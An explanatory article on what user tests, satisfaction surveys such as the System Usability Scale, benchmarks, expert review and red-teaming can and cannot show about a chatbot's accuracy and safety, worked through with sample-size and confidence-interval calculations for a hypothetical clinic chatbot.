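# What user feedback and satisfaction surveys can show about a chatbot's accuracy and safety

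## What do user tests, satisfaction surveys, benchmarks and red-teaming each measure?

A chatbot is a program that answers questions in ordinary language. Most current chatbots run on a large language model, which learns from very large amounts of text how to produce a fitting reply. Before shops, government departments and health services offer a chatbot to the public, they usually want evidence that it works. They often let a small group of people try it and then ask those people whether they were satisfied. They can also watch people use it, count clicks on a feedback button, have experts read its answers, test it on a fixed set of questions, or ask people to attack it. These methods measure different things, so a good result from one may not predict the result of another.

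Suppose a clinic builds a chatbot to answer patients' questions. Twelve people each ask it 10 questions. Afterwards, 10 of them say they are satisfied, and nobody reports a harmful answer, meaning one likely to injure the user or someone else if acted on. The clinic's manager writes that the test shows the chatbot works. But no clinician has read any of the 120 answers, so the clinic doesn't yet know whether they were accurate or safe.

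### Usable, correct, safe

Someone who says a chatbot for patients "works" could mean that patients can easily get what they came for, that its answers are true, or that it is unlikely to harm anyone. A chatbot can meet one of these standards and fail another. Wrong opening hours for a public holiday are mostly harmless, but the right adult dose of a painkiller is dangerous if the person is asking about a small child and didn't mention it. A true answer in dense medical language may be no use to the patient who reads it. According to Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), nearly 70% of users found the 2023 prototype of the British government's chatbot useful, but the same early testing showed that its accuracy and safety needed work.

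*Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (International Organization for Standardization, ISO 9241-11, 2018) defines usability as the extent to which particular users, in a particular setting, can achieve particular goals with effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction. Effectiveness is how accurately and completely users achieve the goals. Efficiency is how much time, effort or money they use relative to the result. Satisfaction is how far their physical, mental and emotional responses to using the system meet their needs and expectations. A survey that asks only about satisfaction therefore gives the clinic no figures for effectiveness or efficiency.

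In that ISO definition, "accurately" refers to the user's success in reaching a goal, not directly to the chatbot's statements. For a chatbot that gives out information, though, the two are hard to separate. A patient who asks whether two medicines are safe together and leaves with the wrong answer has not achieved the goal, however smooth the conversation was. A usability test that follows this definition therefore needs someone to check the answers. Testers who rely on participants' own sense of having finished will miss these failures.

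ISO lists "avoidance of harm from use" as a separate outcome from usability. It covers damage to health, safety, finances or the environment, whether the harm falls on the user or on anyone else. The person harmed may be a patient's child or elderly parent, who doesn't fill in the questionnaire. ISO also defines usability as a result of use in a given setting, not a fixed property of the product. If the clinic's 12 people were receptionists trying the chatbot on their lunch break, their results would be a poor guide to how usable it is for a worried patient at night.

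### How each method works

In a **moderated user test**, a researcher gives a participant tasks, asks them to think aloud, and mostly watches. The method is good at finding where people get stuck and which words or layouts mislead them. *Using moderated usability testing*, the British government's guidance for its service teams, recommends recruiting actual or likely users, allowing 30 to 60 minutes per session, and writing tasks that do not hint at the answer. It also favours letting participants use their own data and documents, because those who play an invented character are less engaged and tend to uncover fewer problems that depend on context. The clinic will therefore probably learn more from a patient asking about her own tablets than from one reading questions from a card.

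A **questionnaire** collects users' ratings after they have finished. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) used one. Testers rated a chatbot's information from 1 to 7 on scales such as unhelpful to helpful, inaccurate to accurate, and dissatisfying to satisfying. They then said whether they trusted the application and would use it again. The accuracy item records perceived accuracy, which is how correct users believe the answers to be. A questionnaire cannot produce a figure for measured accuracy, which is the share of answers found correct when someone checks them against a reference answer or a qualified assessor judges them.

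A **feedback button** is the thumbs-up or thumbs-down control under an answer in a live service. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (*Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, 2026) inspected 40 products with generative AI features and found that 32 asked users for feedback. Thumbs were the most common format, often with a short list of ready-made complaints and a comment box. The clicks cover only the answers that users chose to rate.

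In an **A/B test**, the service randomly assigns each user to one of two versions and compares an outcome, such as the share of users who return or who go on to phone the clinic. Random assignment should make the two groups alike on average, so a large enough difference in the outcome probably comes from the difference between the versions. This makes A/B tests the best of the methods here for questions about cause. But they only compare versions, so version B can beat version A even if both give bad advice. They also measure only the outcome the team chose, and a higher rate of return visits doesn't show that the advice is more accurate or safer.

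In **expert review**, qualified people read answers or whole conversations and mark them against set criteria. In NIST's pilot, seven annotators reviewed 508 conversations. Experts can check whether answers are true in a way that most users cannot, but they sometimes cannot decide. In one set of 741 judgements on whether a chatbot had broken its own rules about what to reveal or withhold, the annotators could not decide in 111 (NIST, 2025).

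A **benchmark** is a fixed set of test questions with a fixed scoring rule, which a team runs on the model without any users. The scorer may be a simple program that compares answers with a key, or an LLM judge, a second language model that grades the first. In February 2026, NIST's *New Report* distinguished two meanings of a benchmark score. Benchmark accuracy is performance on exactly these questions. Generalized accuracy is performance on the wider population of similar questions from which these are a sample, and it is more uncertain because a different sample would have given a different score. The clinic cares about generalized accuracy, specifically on the questions its own patients will ask, which may not resemble those in the benchmark.

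**Red-teaming** is a search for inputs that make the system behave badly. The testers are trying to cause failures, so their success rate doesn't estimate how often ordinary patients will encounter one. If 30 out of 100 attacks succeed, that shows the failures exist and gives some idea of how hard they are to trigger. What red-teamers find also depends on what they look for. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) makes the related point that every benchmark of this sort fixes in advance the harms, types of attack and contexts it covers, and cannot itself show whether those match the harms that occur in use.

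The seven methods sample different things, so a large sample from one can't replace a small sample from another. For example, a benchmark with ten thousand questions still doesn't test the chatbot with any patients.

| Method | What the team observes | Who judges | What the result is a sample of |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moderated user test | Actions and comments during set tasks | The researcher who watches | People (on a handful of tasks) |
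| Questionnaire | Ratings after use | The user | People who respond |
| Feedback button | Clicks on single answers | The user | Answers that someone chose to rate |
| A/B test | Difference in a chosen outcome between two versions | Nobody reads the answers; the team picks the outcome beforehand | People using the live service at the time |
| Expert review | Text of answers or conversations | Qualified assessors | Answers or conversations that the team selects |
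| Benchmark | Answers to fixed questions | A scoring rule or an LLM judge | Questions |
| Red-teaming | Responses to hostile or awkward inputs | The testers, sometimes with separate assessors | Attacks the testers thought of |

NIST's pilot ran several of these methods on the same chatbots. The *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) gave each level of testing its own purpose. Model testing, which resembles a small benchmark, was meant to confirm what a system can do, red-teaming to put it under stress, and field testing to see how people engage with it in regular use. One chatbot planned meals. In model testing, it received prepared prompts, such as a request for Fourth of July hamburgers and hot dogs that accounted for a nut allergy. Red-teamers tried to make it give recipes with forbidden ingredients. Field testers planned a meal around their own diets and stopped when they felt they had what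 they needed.

NIST converted the results to risk scores out of 10, where higher is worse. Expert annotators gave the meal planner 6.30 based on the prepared prompts and 3.56 based on the field testers' conversations. The score from the field testers' own questionnaires was 2.03, so someone who saw only that score would have thought the planner less risky than the annotators did.

Users sometimes judged a chatbot more harshly than annotators did. For a chatbot that discussed television series without spoilers, the field testers' score was 5.00 and the annotators' was 3.58. On the individual items behind that 5.00, testers put the chatbot in the middle of the scale for helpfulness and satisfaction (5.00 each), but gave it a low risk score for accuracy (1.67) and the lowest possible one for revealing spoilers (0.0). The same people, on the same form, gave quite different verdicts on whether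 they liked the chatbot, whether they believed it and whether it had broken its main rule. These are example scores from a pilot, and the annotators and testers answered different questions, so the exact gaps deserve little weight.

### Evidence for which claim?

The quality of a piece of evidence is how much it should change belief in a particular claim. A practical test is how much more likely the result would be if the claim were true than if it were false. If the clinic's chatbot had been baffling to use, 10 satisfied people out of 12 would be a surprising result, so the ratings are some evidence that the chatbot is usable. But if one answer in ten had contained a wrong dose, the ratings would have been lower only if the patients had noticed. To the extent that they would not have, the ratings should hardly change anyone's belief about accuracy. A pharmacist's marking of 500 typed answers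 is strong evidence about whether the answers are correct, but almost none about whether a patient with poor eyesight can find the text box.

Validity is the degree to which a measure reflects what it is said to measure. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a criterion, which can be observed directly, from a construct, which is abstract and has to be measured through a stand-in. In the paper's example, a system solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. That result is reasonable support for the claim that the system can also answer textbook questions on linear algebra, which is a criterion. It is much weaker support for the claim that the system reasons like a human expert, a construct that also includes common sense and adaptability. The wider the gap between what someone measured and what they claim, the more evidence they need.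 For the clinic, the share of the 120 answers that agree with medical guidance is a criterion, while trustworthiness is a construct.

Two kinds of validity matter most here. A measure has criterion validity if it agrees with or predicts a standard that people already have reason to accept. The clinic could check this by having a pharmacist mark the chatbot's answers and seeing whether patients rated the wrong ones lower. A measure has construct validity if it captures all of the abstract concept it is meant to measure and nothing else. It can fail by leaving part of the concept out, as when a "safety test" contains no question about an emergency, or by picking up something extra. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which concerns experiments on how AI affects people's performance, gives the example of scores that rise because AI makes the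 work more fluent or longer, while the skill being studied does not change. A satisfaction rating may likewise reflect a chatbot's speed or politeness.

Adding more measures helps less if they share a weakness. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) points out that several indicators can agree because they have the same bias, so their agreement counts as evidence only when there is a good explanation of why they track the property in question. Satisfaction ratings, thumbs-up and trust scores all come from users, so all three will miss any kind of error that users cannot see. The paper also says that validity depends on the specific use. A diagnostic system may agree closely with ophthalmologists on past cases, but a clinic would still need further evidence before letting it guide referrals.

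Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a policy brief by some of the same researchers, reduces the procedure to asking what someone claims, what they tested, and whether the two match. The clinic's manager claims that the chatbot works, but the test recorded only whether 12 people liked it after 10 questions each and whether any of them reported harm.

On usability, the clinic knows that most of the 12 users were satisfied, but not whether they reached their goals or how long they took. Recordings of the sessions might show both. It does not know how accurate the 120 answers were, because nobody has checked them. On safety, it knows only that nobody reported a harmful answer. There may have been none, or users may have failed to recognise one, or recognised it and not reported it, or never asked the sort of question that produces one. A clinician who read all 120 answers could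 probably find any harmful ones that users missed or did not report, but could not tell how the chatbot would answer questions that nobody asked.

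## What can a small user test find, and how many people does it need?

If patients often misread a warning, the clinic will very likely see it happen in 12 sessions. Twelve people can give only a rough estimate of the share of patients who would be satisfied. A wrong dose that appears in one conversation in a thousand will almost certainly not turn up.

### The chance that someone meets a problem

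Suppose a problem affects a share p of users, so each tester has probability p of running into it. One tester misses it with probability 1 − p. If the testers don't influence one another, all n of them miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one tester meets it is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a problem affects 31% of users, the chance that at least one of five testers will encounter it is 1 − 0.69^5, or about 84%. The chance falls quickly as problems get rarer.

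| Share of users affected | Chance that 5 testers meet it | Chance that 12 testers meet it | Testers needed for an 80% chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 31% | 84% | 99% | 5 |
| 10% | 41% | 72% | 16 |
| 1% | 5% | 11% | 161 |

### Where the "five users" rule came from

Many teams have heard that five users are enough. *The Science of Usability Testing* (Fox, 2015) traces this idea to two experiments that Robert Virzi published in the early 1990s. In one, 20 students ran into 40 problems with an electronic calendar, and in the other, 12 members of the public ran into 13 problems with a voicemail system. Virzi then drew random smaller groups from each set of participants and found that four or five people revealed, on average, about 80% of the problems that the full set had found. That percentage excludes any problem that everyone in the full set missed.

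Nielsen and Landauer (1993), in *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, fitted a version of the formula to five user tests and six studies in which evaluators inspected an interface themselves. If an interface has N problems, the number found after i sessions is N(1 − (1 − λ)^i), where λ is the chance that an average session uncovers an average problem. The mean λ was 0.31, which gives the 84% for five testers. Syntagm (2001) wrote that the answer to how many users a test needs had been "about five" since that paper.

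But λ ranged from 0.12 to 0.58 across the studies. Five sessions would find 47% of the problems at the low end and 99% at the high end. The lowest value came from a large office system in which 15 testers found 145 problems. Of those problems, 76 came up for only one tester each, which Nielsen and Landauer took as a sign that more remained. Other teams can use the same check. If most of the problems on their list came up only once, the list is probably far from complete.

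A team can also estimate λ from its own sessions. Suppose one session finds 10 problems on average, and two sessions together find 17 different ones. Then λ is 2 − 17/10, or 0.3, and the estimated total is 10/0.3, or about 33 problems. Nielsen and Landauer found that such estimates vary widely with two or three people and become reasonably consistent from about six.

Using rough figures for costs and benefits, they put the best number of test users at 7 for a small project, 15 for a medium-to-large one and 20 for a very large one. Their earlier suggestion of about five was advice for teams on tight budgets, who would fix what they found and test again, not a claim that five testers find everything worth finding. A clinic that tests its chatbot once with five people and then launches it has skipped the repeat testing.

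### The case against five

In 2001 Jared Spool and Will Schroeder reported tests of websites that sold music and videos. According to Fox, they found 378 problems in all. On one site the first five people uncovered only 35% of the problems, and new ones kept appearing through all 18 sessions. Perfetti, in *Eight is Not Enough*, describes what is almost certainly the same test. The researchers, who had been telling clients that eight users were usually enough, gave experienced online shoppers money to buy CDs of their choice and recorded 247 obstacles to a purchase. They estimated that the site had more than 600, which would have taken about 90 sessions to find. The 35% is presumably a share of the 247, because 35% of 600 would have left very few for the later users to find. If so, the first five people found about 14% of the estimated total.

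Perfetti's explanation is that no two users looked for the same product or approached the site in the same way. Earlier tests had mostly used software that limited people to a small set of activities. Some serious problems first appeared with later users, so stopping early would have missed them.

*Beyond the five-user assumption* (Faulkner, 2003) examined how much a small test's results depend on who happens to take part. Sixty people with varying computer experience used a timesheet program, and Faulkner drew 100 random groups of each size from them. Groups of five found about 86% of the known problems on average, close to the traditional figure, but one group found only 55% and some found 99%.

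| People in the group | Average share of known problems found | Share found by the worst group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 86% | 55% |
| 10 | 95% | 82% |
| 15 | 97% | 90% |
| 20 | 98% | 95% |
| 30 | 99% | 97% |

A real team tests one group, not 100, and can't tell whether that group was a lucky one. I would therefore look at the worst case in the table first. Going from five people to ten adds nine points to the average but 27 to the worst case.

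The formula also misleads when some problems are more common than others. If half of an interface's problems each affect 60% of users and the other half each affect 2%, the average is 31%, so the formula predicts that five testers will find 84% of the problems. They will actually find 99% of the common problems and 10% of the rare ones, or about 54% overall. The team will keep seeing the same common problems and may conclude that there is little left to find.

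### Official sample sizes

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices such as infusion pumps, called 15 people a practical minimum for user tests in its 2016 guidance, citing Faulkner's results. It said that some types of device may need more. It also rejected any formula for the correct number, because the chance of meeting a problem varies with the user, the setting and the problem, and is unknown before the test. The agency reissued the guidance, *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2026), in August 2026. Research Collective lists three updates, to the definitions, the documentation section and an appendix on reports, none of which concerns sample size. According to Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026), the agency still expects representative users from each distinct group.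 Patients and nurses who use the same device would usually count as two groups.

Fox, who works at the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, gives a general guideline of 5 to 10 people per user group for finding problems and 20 to 30 for measuring something. Some US government agencies stop at nine people because testing ten or more requires a slow clearance process through the Office of Management and Budget.

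### Why chatbot errors are harder to find

The five-user rule works best for faults that are stable, visible and common. If the clinic's "send" button is hard to find, it is hard to find in every session, and a researcher can watch people look for it. Chatbots have many faults like this. For example, patients may not realise that the chatbot can't see their medical records, and a few sessions would probably reveal that.

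A wrong answer is different because it can appear only if a patient asks a question that can produce it, and there is no limit to what patients might ask. The chatbot then has to get that question wrong during the test, which may not happen because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. Someone also has to notice the error. Nielsen and Landauer made a similar point about ordinary interfaces, where the user has to experience a problem and the experimenter has to recognise it. With a chatbot, both may read a fluent wrong answer without realising it is wrong.

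These chances multiply. Suppose 1 patient in 20 asks about a child's dose, the chatbot gets it wrong 1 time in 5, and someone in the room notices half of the errors. Then p, the chance that one session reveals the problem, is 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.005. Twelve sessions have a 6% chance of revealing it, and it would take more than 300 sessions to have an 80% chance. The numbers are invented, but an error could easily be rarer than this and still reach many patients in a busy service.

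User tests can miss severe problems more easily in a chatbot than in ordinary software. Nielsen and Landauer cite Virzi's finding that user tests are much more likely to catch severe problems than minor ones. That makes sense when severe problems stop people from finishing a task, but a patient whom a chatbot tells to take a dangerous dose may finish quickly and thank the chatbot.

### Finding a problem and estimating a rate

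One patient who misreads a warning is enough to show that patients can misread it, and the clinic can change the wording without knowing how many others would make the same mistake. Sample size matters much more if the manager wants to report a rate. If 1 of 5 testers misreads the warning, the share of similar patients who would misread it could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 62%.

That range is a 95% confidence interval: the range of true values compatible with the result, by a method that captures the true value in about 95% of repeated samples. For small samples, the Wilson interval is a good choice. If x of n people are satisfied, p̂ = x/n and z = 1.96, its two ends are:

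(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The simpler textbook formula, p̂ ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), fails badly with so few testers. If all five are satisfied, it gives an interval from 100% to 100%, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty. The Wilson interval runs from 57% to 100%.

| Satisfied users | Share | 95% Wilson interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 of 5 | 100% | 57–100% |
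| 10 of 12 | 83% | 55–95% |
| 20 of 25 | 80% | 61–91% |
| 100 of 120 | 83% | 76–89% |
| 1,000 of 1,200 | 83% | 81–85% |

The clinic's 10 out of 12 could therefore come from a service that satisfies nearly all its patients or from one that disappoints almost half of them. Small samples are even less reliable for comparing two versions. If the clinic rewrites the chatbot and 8 of the next 12 people are satisfied, the new interval is 39% to 86%. The rewrite may have made the chatbot worse, or the second group may have been harder to please. Even with the conventional 20 to 30 people, the interval is about 30 points wide when around 80% are satisfied.

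If nobody reports harm, the same caution applies, because zero cases in a small sample don't imply a rate of zero.

### Why 120 answers are worth fewer than 120

If a pharmacist marks all 120 of the clinic's answers, the sample is much bigger than the 12 people who received them, but answers to the same person tend to be alike. Someone who asks ten questions about one blood-pressure tablet, all in the same vague wording, may get ten good answers or ten bad ones. An early mistake can also carry over into later replies in the same conversation.

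Statisticians call this clustering. For n people with m answers each, the number of independent answers that would give the same precision is roughly:

nm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here ρ (rho) measures how alike the answers within one person's set are. If ρ is 0, they are no more alike than answers to different people, and the 120 answers count as 120 independent ones. If ρ is 1, each person's answers are either all right or all wrong, so the 120 answers count as only 12 independent ones. If ρ is 0.2, the clinic's 120 answers count as 120/2.8, or about 43.

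Suppose the pharmacist finds that 108 of the 120 answers (90%) are correct. If the answers were independent, the Wilson interval would be 83% to 94%. With an effective sample size of 43 instead of 120, it is 78% to 96%. The value 0.2 is only an illustration. The clinic would have to estimate its own value from the marked answers, and that is hard to do well with 12 people.

The formula also implies that recruiting more people helps more than having each person ask more questions. If the same 12 people each ask 20 questions, the clinic's 240 answers count as 50 independent answers. If the clinic instead recruits 12 more people and all 24 ask 10 questions each, the 240 answers count as about 86. With only 12 people and a ρ of 0.2, the total can never exceed 60, however many questions they ask.

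These adjustments deal with chance. They don't help if the questions are unlike the ones patients will ask, which depends largely on who takes part.

### Who takes part

The easiest people to recruit are staff, volunteers interested in the technology, and people who are comfortable with computers, but none of these groups is much like the clinic's patients as a whole. Staff know the medical terms and what the service offers, so they ask clearer questions. The chatbot may therefore give them better answers, which would skew measured accuracy as well as satisfaction.

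Huang and Hong (2025), in *Exploring User Behavior and Validation Proficiency in Assessing Responses*, asked 15 people to judge ChatGPT's answers to questions about Alzheimer's disease. All were aged 22 to 27, came from the researchers' own institution, had backgrounds in fields such as computer science and had used such systems before. Using only what they already knew, none of them marked as incorrect a false answer that tremor is common in Alzheimer's. We can't infer from this how an elderly patient or a worried spouse would have done, even if the study had included many more computing students. Huang and Hong acknowledge that their participants were few and relatively tech-savvy.

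A larger sample can make a biased result more misleading by making it look certain. Suppose half of the clinic's patients are confident with computers and half are not, and the chatbot satisfies 90% of the first group and 50% of the second. The true satisfaction rate is 70%. If nine in ten testers come from the confident group, the expected result is 86%. With 12 testers, the confidence interval would probably be wide enough to include 70%. With 1,200, it would run from about 84% to 88%, which excludes the true rate.

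Skewed recruitment matters less when the aim is only to find faults. Frik and colleagues tested a prototype feedback tool on 13 eBay buyers and sellers recruited through the company's user panel. People on a company's panel are probably more engaged than most of its customers, so I would not use them to estimate how many customers would use the tool. But if a panel member misunderstands a label, the label needs work. If panel members understand it, that is weaker evidence that the label is clear, because it may still confuse a newcomer.

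### What small tests do well

A moderated test with a few people can explain why something goes wrong, which a large survey often can't. In a hypothetical example from FDA's guidance, three participants start flushing an infusion line while it is still attached to the patient. The observers see the error but understand it only after the interviews, when the participants say that the options on the screen confused them. Two others found the same screen confusing but didn't make the error. The designers change the screen, and nobody makes the error in the next test.

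In another of the FDA's examples, American users type a patient's weight in pounds into a device that accepts only kilograms. A parent could easily make the same mistake when asking the clinic's chatbot about a child's dose. The designers may never have thought of this mistake, and one test session could be enough to reveal it. People who bring their own questions will also ask about a neighbour's tablets, describe a symptom in slang, or put three problems into one sentence.

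Small user tests are also good at finding warnings that people misunderstand. A patient who scrolls past "this is not a diagnosis" may have read it, ignored it or taken it to mean that nothing is wrong. The FDA recommends asking open-ended, neutral questions to check what people have understood. The clinic could ask "What would you do now?" after the chatbot recommends urgent care. The FDA also says that interviews can't replace observation, because someone may make several errors, notice none of them and have no complaints.

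A second observer can catch problems that the first misses. Fox describes an experiment in which four evaluators reviewed the same recordings. Together they listed 93 problems, but only 20% of these appeared on all four lists, and 46% appeared on just one. For a clinic that struggles to recruit patients, adding an observer may be the cheapest way to learn more from the sessions it already has.

Asking people to think aloud can change the results. In the strict version, the researcher says little beyond "keep talking". Most usability testers are more conversational and ask questions like "Why did you do that?" Fox reports one study in which the strict version had no effect on performance, while a more relaxed version slowed people down and increased their mental workload. In another study, a coaching style led to more completed tasks and higher satisfaction. If a friendly researcher sat and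 chatted with the clinic's 12 testers throughout, some of their satisfaction may have come from the researcher's help. To measure satisfaction, the clinic would do better to ask people who had used the chatbot on their own.

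## What do satisfaction questionnaires measure, and how far can self-reports be trusted?

Suppose the clinic lets its next 12 patients use the chatbot on their own and then gives them a questionnaire. It may well choose the System Usability Scale (SUS), which has ten statements and produces a score from 0 to 100. A high score would be decent evidence that these patients found the chatbot easy to use, but almost no evidence that its answers were right.

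### Inside the System Usability Scale

In *SUS*, a retrospective on the System Usability Scale, Brooke describes developing the questionnaire in the 1980s at Digital Equipment, a computer company. Customers tried office software in sessions of about half an hour, so the questionnaire had to be short. Brooke had 20 colleagues rate two programs against 50 statements. One program was very easy to use, and the other was almost impossible to use, even for skilled people. Brooke then kept ten statements whose ratings were closely correlated.

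A correlation (r) runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means two measures have no linear relationship and 1 means they rise together perfectly. Brooke's ten statements had correlations of 0.7 to 0.9 with one another, ignoring the sign. Brooke's procedure finds statements that distinguish easy software from difficult software, but nobody checked whether they also distinguish correct output from wrong output.

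Users rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Each odd-numbered statement, which is positive, contributes its rating minus 1, and each even-numbered statement, which is negative, contributes 5 minus its rating. Multiplying the total by 2.5 gives the score.

Imagine a patient who asks about her daughter's fever medicine. The chatbot gives her the wrong dose in a clear, friendly answer, and she doesn't notice. She might fill in the form like this:

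| Statement, in brief | Her rating | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Would like to use it often | 3 | 2 |
| 2. Needlessly complex | 2 | 3 |
| 3. Easy to use | 5 | 4 |
| 4. Would need technical help | 1 | 4 |
| 5. Functions fit together well | 4 | 3 |
| 6. Too inconsistent | 2 | 3 |
| 7. Most people would learn it quickly | 5 | 4 |
| 8. Cumbersome | 2 | 3 |
| 9. Felt confident using it | 4 | 3 |
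| 10. Had to learn a lot first | 2 | 3 |
| Total | | 32 |

Her score is 32 × 2.5, or 80. MeasuringU, a user-research company, found an average of 68 across 500 products, so she rated the chatbot above average even though it gave her the wrong dose.

None of the ten statements is about whether the answers are correct. The sixth, on inconsistency, might reflect contradictory answers if the patient notices the contradiction. The ninth, on confidence, could even produce a higher score for a wrong answer, because someone who believes a wrong dose may feel more confident than someone whom the chatbot rightly sent to a pharmacist. The first, on frequent use, suits a clinic poorly because patients may hope not to need the chatbot often.

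People often misread SUS scores as percentages. A score of 68 means that the product is about as easy to use as the middle product in MeasuringU's collection, not that 68% of users were satisfied. Brooke chose a range of 0 to 100 because managers would understand it more readily than 10 to 50. Scores from small samples are also imprecise. In MeasuringU's simulations, the average from five users was within six points of the large-sample average only half the time, and within about 17 points 95% of the time.

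HRI Scale Database's *System Usability Scale (SUS)* (2025), an entry in a catalogue of questionnaire reviews, notes that Brooke's original 1996 paper reported no test of reliability or validity. Other researchers have since tested both. Brooke cites correlations of 0.79 and 0.95 with two other usability questionnaires, which is good evidence that the SUS measures how easy people think a system is to use. But those questionnaires also record opinions, so the correlations don't show that people who gave a system high scores got what they needed from it.

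Brooke also reports that people who had seen a system for only five or six seconds gave it scores very similar to those given after extended use. Scores after about ten minutes were different, and nobody has explained why. First impressions may be a fair guide to a chatbot's ease of use, but users can't check its medical advice that quickly.

Before writing the SUS, Brooke had studied displays for industrial operators and decision aids for doctors. In that research, users' opinions mattered little, because safety depended on whether people reached the right conclusion. Opinions mattered more for office software, because a reputation for being difficult could put off buyers. Mistakes by the clinic's chatbot could have consequences more like those of a bad decision aid, even though the chatbot may look like office software.

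### Questionnaires written for chatbots

The SUS has no statements about conversation, so researchers have written scales that do. *Usability testing of a healthcare chatbot* (Holmes et al., 2019) introduced the Chatbot Usability Questionnaire, which has 16 statements on topics such as the chatbot's personality, whether it understood the user and how it handled mistakes. *The Chatbot Usability Scale* (Borsci et al., 2022) introduced the BOT Usability Scale, which originally had 15 items. A later version has 11, including one on whether the user feels that the responses were accurate.

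| Measure | Closest item to accuracy | Main validation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System Usability Scale | None | Agreement with other usability questionnaires; norms from many products |
| Chatbot Usability Questionnaire | Whether responses were useful, appropriate and informative | A later test on chatbots of deliberately different quality |
| BOT Usability Scale | Whether responses felt accurate | Analysis of how items group together, in several languages; agreement with a short usability scale |
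| One satisfaction question | None | Varies, because teams word it differently |
| Likelihood to recommend (0 to 10) | None | Relationship with customer loyalty |

The chatbot scales are probably better for measuring whether patients felt understood. But even the BOT Usability Scale measures only perceived accuracy, and its validation doesn't show that users give lower ratings to wrong answers.

A single question is quicker, but its wording matters a lot. Gencer, Mena and colleagues (2026), in *A Co-Designed and Bilingual WhatsApp-Based Chatbot Intervention (PflegeBot) for Informal Caregivers*, report "overall satisfaction" of 4.02 out of 5. The question asked people how much they had enjoyed the chatbot, and they could have enjoyed it without finding it useful.

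If the clinic reports both a System Usability Scale (SUS) score and a rating of how likely people are to recommend the chatbot, it is partly reporting the same opinion twice. MeasuringU found that SUS scores account for around 40% of what makes customers recommend software and websites, and that dividing a SUS score by ten gives a reasonable estimate of the recommendation rating.

Teams that write their own questionnaires also risk including items that don't measure the same thing. In *Meta-Analysis of Correlations Among Usability Measures*, Hornbæk and Law (2007) calculated Cronbach's alpha, which is higher when items that should measure the same thing get similar answers. The usual minimum is 0.70. Standard questionnaires ranged from 0.73 to 0.95, but home-made ones ranged from 0.21 to 0.92, and six of the 20 home-made ones fell below the minimum.

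An accuracy question that researchers write themselves can still be useful if the people answering it are qualified to judge. In *Initial testing of the College Parent Guide*, Trager, Hatch and colleagues (2026) asked 17 experts whether a chatbot's answers about student drinking were factually correct and whether its advice could do harm. In response to an overall question, sixteen agreed that the chatbot would give parents reliable, safe information. Yet two had rated at least one answer to a standard question as harmful or somewhat harmful, so at least one of those two must have agreed with the overall statement. The researchers checked the flagged answers to standard questions and found nothing unsafe, but if they had asked only the overall question, they would not have known which answers to check.

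### What recent SUS scores show

In *A Chatbot to Meet Parents' Information Needs for Sickle Cell Trait*, Madeo, Gauchel and colleagues (2026) gave 250 parents a mock letter saying that a newborn had sickle cell trait, which means the baby is healthy but carries one altered gene. The parents then used a chatbot that explained the result, and they gave the chatbot a mean SUS score of 73 (standard deviation 22).

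With 250 parents, the 95% confidence interval for the mean is about 70 to 76, so the average for parents like these is probably a little above 68. But the scores vary widely, with a standard deviation of 22. If they followed a bell curve, about four in ten parents would have scored the chatbot below 68. That figure is rough because SUS scores are usually lopsided, but a clinic that saw only the mean could easily overlook a large group of parents who struggled.

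This chatbot was also fully scripted. A team that included genetic counsellors wrote its answers in advance, partly to avoid the inaccurate statements that language models sometimes produce. The team therefore relied on the script for accuracy, not on the SUS. Another clinic's chatbot that runs on a language model could score 73 without that safeguard.

Gencer and colleagues tested PflegeBot, which sent 84 scheduled WhatsApp messages to people caring for relatives or friends in Germany. Its mean score on the System Usability Scale was 82, well above average. But only 46 of the 102 people who joined the study completed the scale, and the others may have liked the chatbot less. Only one of the 45 people who answered a question about its searchable caregiving information said they had used it. The score therefore mostly reflects people's experience of receiving daily messages rather than asking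 the chatbot questions.

### Two ratings from the same person

*React-to-Me* (Mohammadi, Almodaresi and colleagues, 2025) describes a chatbot that answers questions about human biology from an expert-checked database. The researchers put a survey online for 29 weeks and got 27 anonymous responses, of which 85% were favourable about factual accuracy. Ratings of accuracy correlated with overall satisfaction at 0.81, the highest of any item, while ratings of conciseness correlated with it at only 0.21. The researchers concluded that users care more about reliable facts than about style.

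They may be right, since many respondents were biomedical professionals, but the correlation is weak evidence for it. The same people gave both ratings on the same form, so a general liking for the chatbot could have raised both. Suppose each rating is the sum of a general impression G and some unrelated noise e, with the same amount of noise in each. The correlation between them is then:

r = Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(e))

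Here Var is the variance, a measure of how much something differs between people. If the general impression accounts for 81% of the variance in each rating, the correlation between the ratings is 0.81, even if no respondent has checked any facts.

The halo effect is the spread of one impression to other judgements. In *The Halo Effect* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson showed students a filmed interview with a college teacher who spoke English with a foreign accent. Some students saw him act warmly and others coldly. Those who saw the warm version rated his appearance, mannerisms and accent as more appealing, although he was the same man with the same accent. They generally didn't realise that their liking for him had affected the other ratings. A polite chatbot could plausibly get higher ratings for accuracy in the same way.

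Cause could also run in the other direction, since a biologist who enjoyed using React-to-Me may assume that it was accurate. The sample is also small. With 27 people, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.62 to 0.91 for the correlation of 0.81 and about 0.33 to 0.81 for the ease-of-use correlation of 0.63, so it is uncertain which correlation is stronger.

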